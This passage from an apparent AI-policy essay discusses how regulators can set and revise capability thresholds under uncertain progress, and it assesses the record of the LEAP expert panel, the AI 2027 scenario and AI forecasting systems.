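Officials can publish a new estimate every month without changing the law each time. Frequent changes to the threshold could undermine legal certainty for developers planning long training runs, so officials can amend it only on fixed dates and leave runs already under way under the old rule. However, a developer who expects a stricter rule can then start a run early to escape it. Leaving the threshold alone doesn't give developers much certainty, because the Commission can amend it whenever it thinks an amendment necessary.

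Noisy estimates may also cause needless policy reversals. If a capability is exactly at the threshold for a restriction, and an institute measures it every month with some random error, about half the readings will be above the threshold. An official who follows the latest reading will change policy every two months on average, even though the capability has not changed.

Using two thresholds instead of one largely solves this. If the official imposes the restriction only when a reading is at least one standard deviation above the level, and lifts it only when a reading is at least one standard deviation below, they reverse the decision about every six months. With the thresholds two standard deviations from the level, reversals occur about every 44 months. The wider gap also slows the response to real changes, so it suits policies that are hard to reverse.

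A more radical objection is that safety margins, or duties triggered by tests, can replace up-to-date trend estimates altogether. Margins work for quantities that change slowly, but they have to be very large for those that change fast. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, a threshold set today must be a ninth of the current requirement to cover that capability in two years, and it will cover many harmless models in the meantime.

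Tying a duty to a trigger works better. A duty that begins when a model completes a certain simulated attack will start on the right day even if the trend changes, provided that someone tests the model and the test is still hard enough. But that trigger comes too late for anything that takes 18 months to prepare. Officials then need an earlier trigger, and they need an estimate of the growth rate to choose it.

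An early-warning trigger can come too late if the trend estimate behind it is wrong. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete 40-hour tasks, and a response takes 18 months to prepare. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about sixfold in 18 months, so preparation should start when models reach 6.7 hours. If they really double every four months, models will go from 6.7 to 40 hours in about ten months, and the response will be eight months late. Preparation should have started at 1.8 hours.

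### Asking a panel of experts

Officials who need a forecast can extend a trend line or ask people who follow the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, discusses whether expert forecasts are reliable. A long-term study of political forecasting had found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But progress in computer hardware and several other technologies had been regular enough for experts to use in their forecasts, and combining many people's forecasts usually beats relying on one person picked at random.

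The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the largest continuing test of this in AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have forecast unusually well on other subjects. Panellists give probabilities and numbers for specific dates, so the institute can score their forecasts later.

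Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether a shift in the results comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. Earlier surveys drew new samples. The median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years.

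The LEAP panel's rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only a little between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The panel used a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

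### The panel's record

The panel's forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released nine days before the survey closed, scored 33%.

One reader replied under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined. That makes the jump look smaller, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the forecast, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about 5% of the time. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost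 everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, though the two accounts may use different sets of problems.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is a clearer example of what may have gone wrong. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

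Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's original estimate from March 2025. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. A trend estimate that was a year out of date would therefore have produced the experts' answer, though they may not have reasoned this way. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours. He says his earlier forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and often aimed halfway between the two rates.

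For longer periods, the experts expected slower progress than even the old trend implied. They gave a 50% chance that a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months, the task length would reach eight hours in September 2027.

Todd finds the same error in revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. One acceleration in AI would produce all of these misses, so they should not be counted as separate failures. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The panel's forecasts would therefore have been more useful to an official planning for job losses than to one preparing for new capabilities.

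### The gap with the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress than LEAP's median expert. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best humans at nearly all mental work by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. Together, these two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

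Part of the gap exists because the forecasts describe different things. LEAP's definition requires an AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *AI 2027* describes the outcome its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. These differences are too small to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

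The record so far favours the AI Futures Project on near-term progress. Todd cites the project's own assessment that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. If that pace continued, developments the scenario put at the end of 2027 would arrive between about May 2028 and March 2029. The scenario was too slow on revenue, projecting $38 billion annualised for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

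That doesn't settle the date of AGI, because benchmark scores could improve steadily for years while AI still can't do the work of some occupations. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from its 2022 forecasting tournament whether short-term accuracy correlates with medium-term accuracy, but many of the questions don't resolve until 2030. For a rule that will apply in two years, near-term accuracy matters most, and an official should treat LEAP's median on capabilities as a cautious estimate and plan for faster progress.

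### Forecasts that can outlast a trend

In later LEAP rounds, experts forecast outcomes under different rates of AI progress, which partly avoids this weakness. In the May and June 2026 round, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. An official who learns that progress is rapid can switch to the higher forecast without waiting for a new survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* extends the approach to health and economic growth, using a survey that closed on 7 July.

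Conditional forecasts depend heavily on how the scenarios are worded. A critic quoted in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that the panel's slow scenario already assumed faster progress than several outside forecasts did. The error the title refers to concerned the probabilities of the scenarios. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge events, rather than giving their own probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

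AI systems can now produce forecasts much faster than a human panel can. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses a group of AI models to update risk estimates in near real time, on a dashboard it launched in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

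Forecasts have two limits that matter for policy. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and a new test is still under way. Accuracy also falls the further away an event is. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found superforecasters as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. A rule that takes 18 months needs a forecast at least 550 days ahead, and a good score in a one-season tournament is weak evidence of skill over that period.
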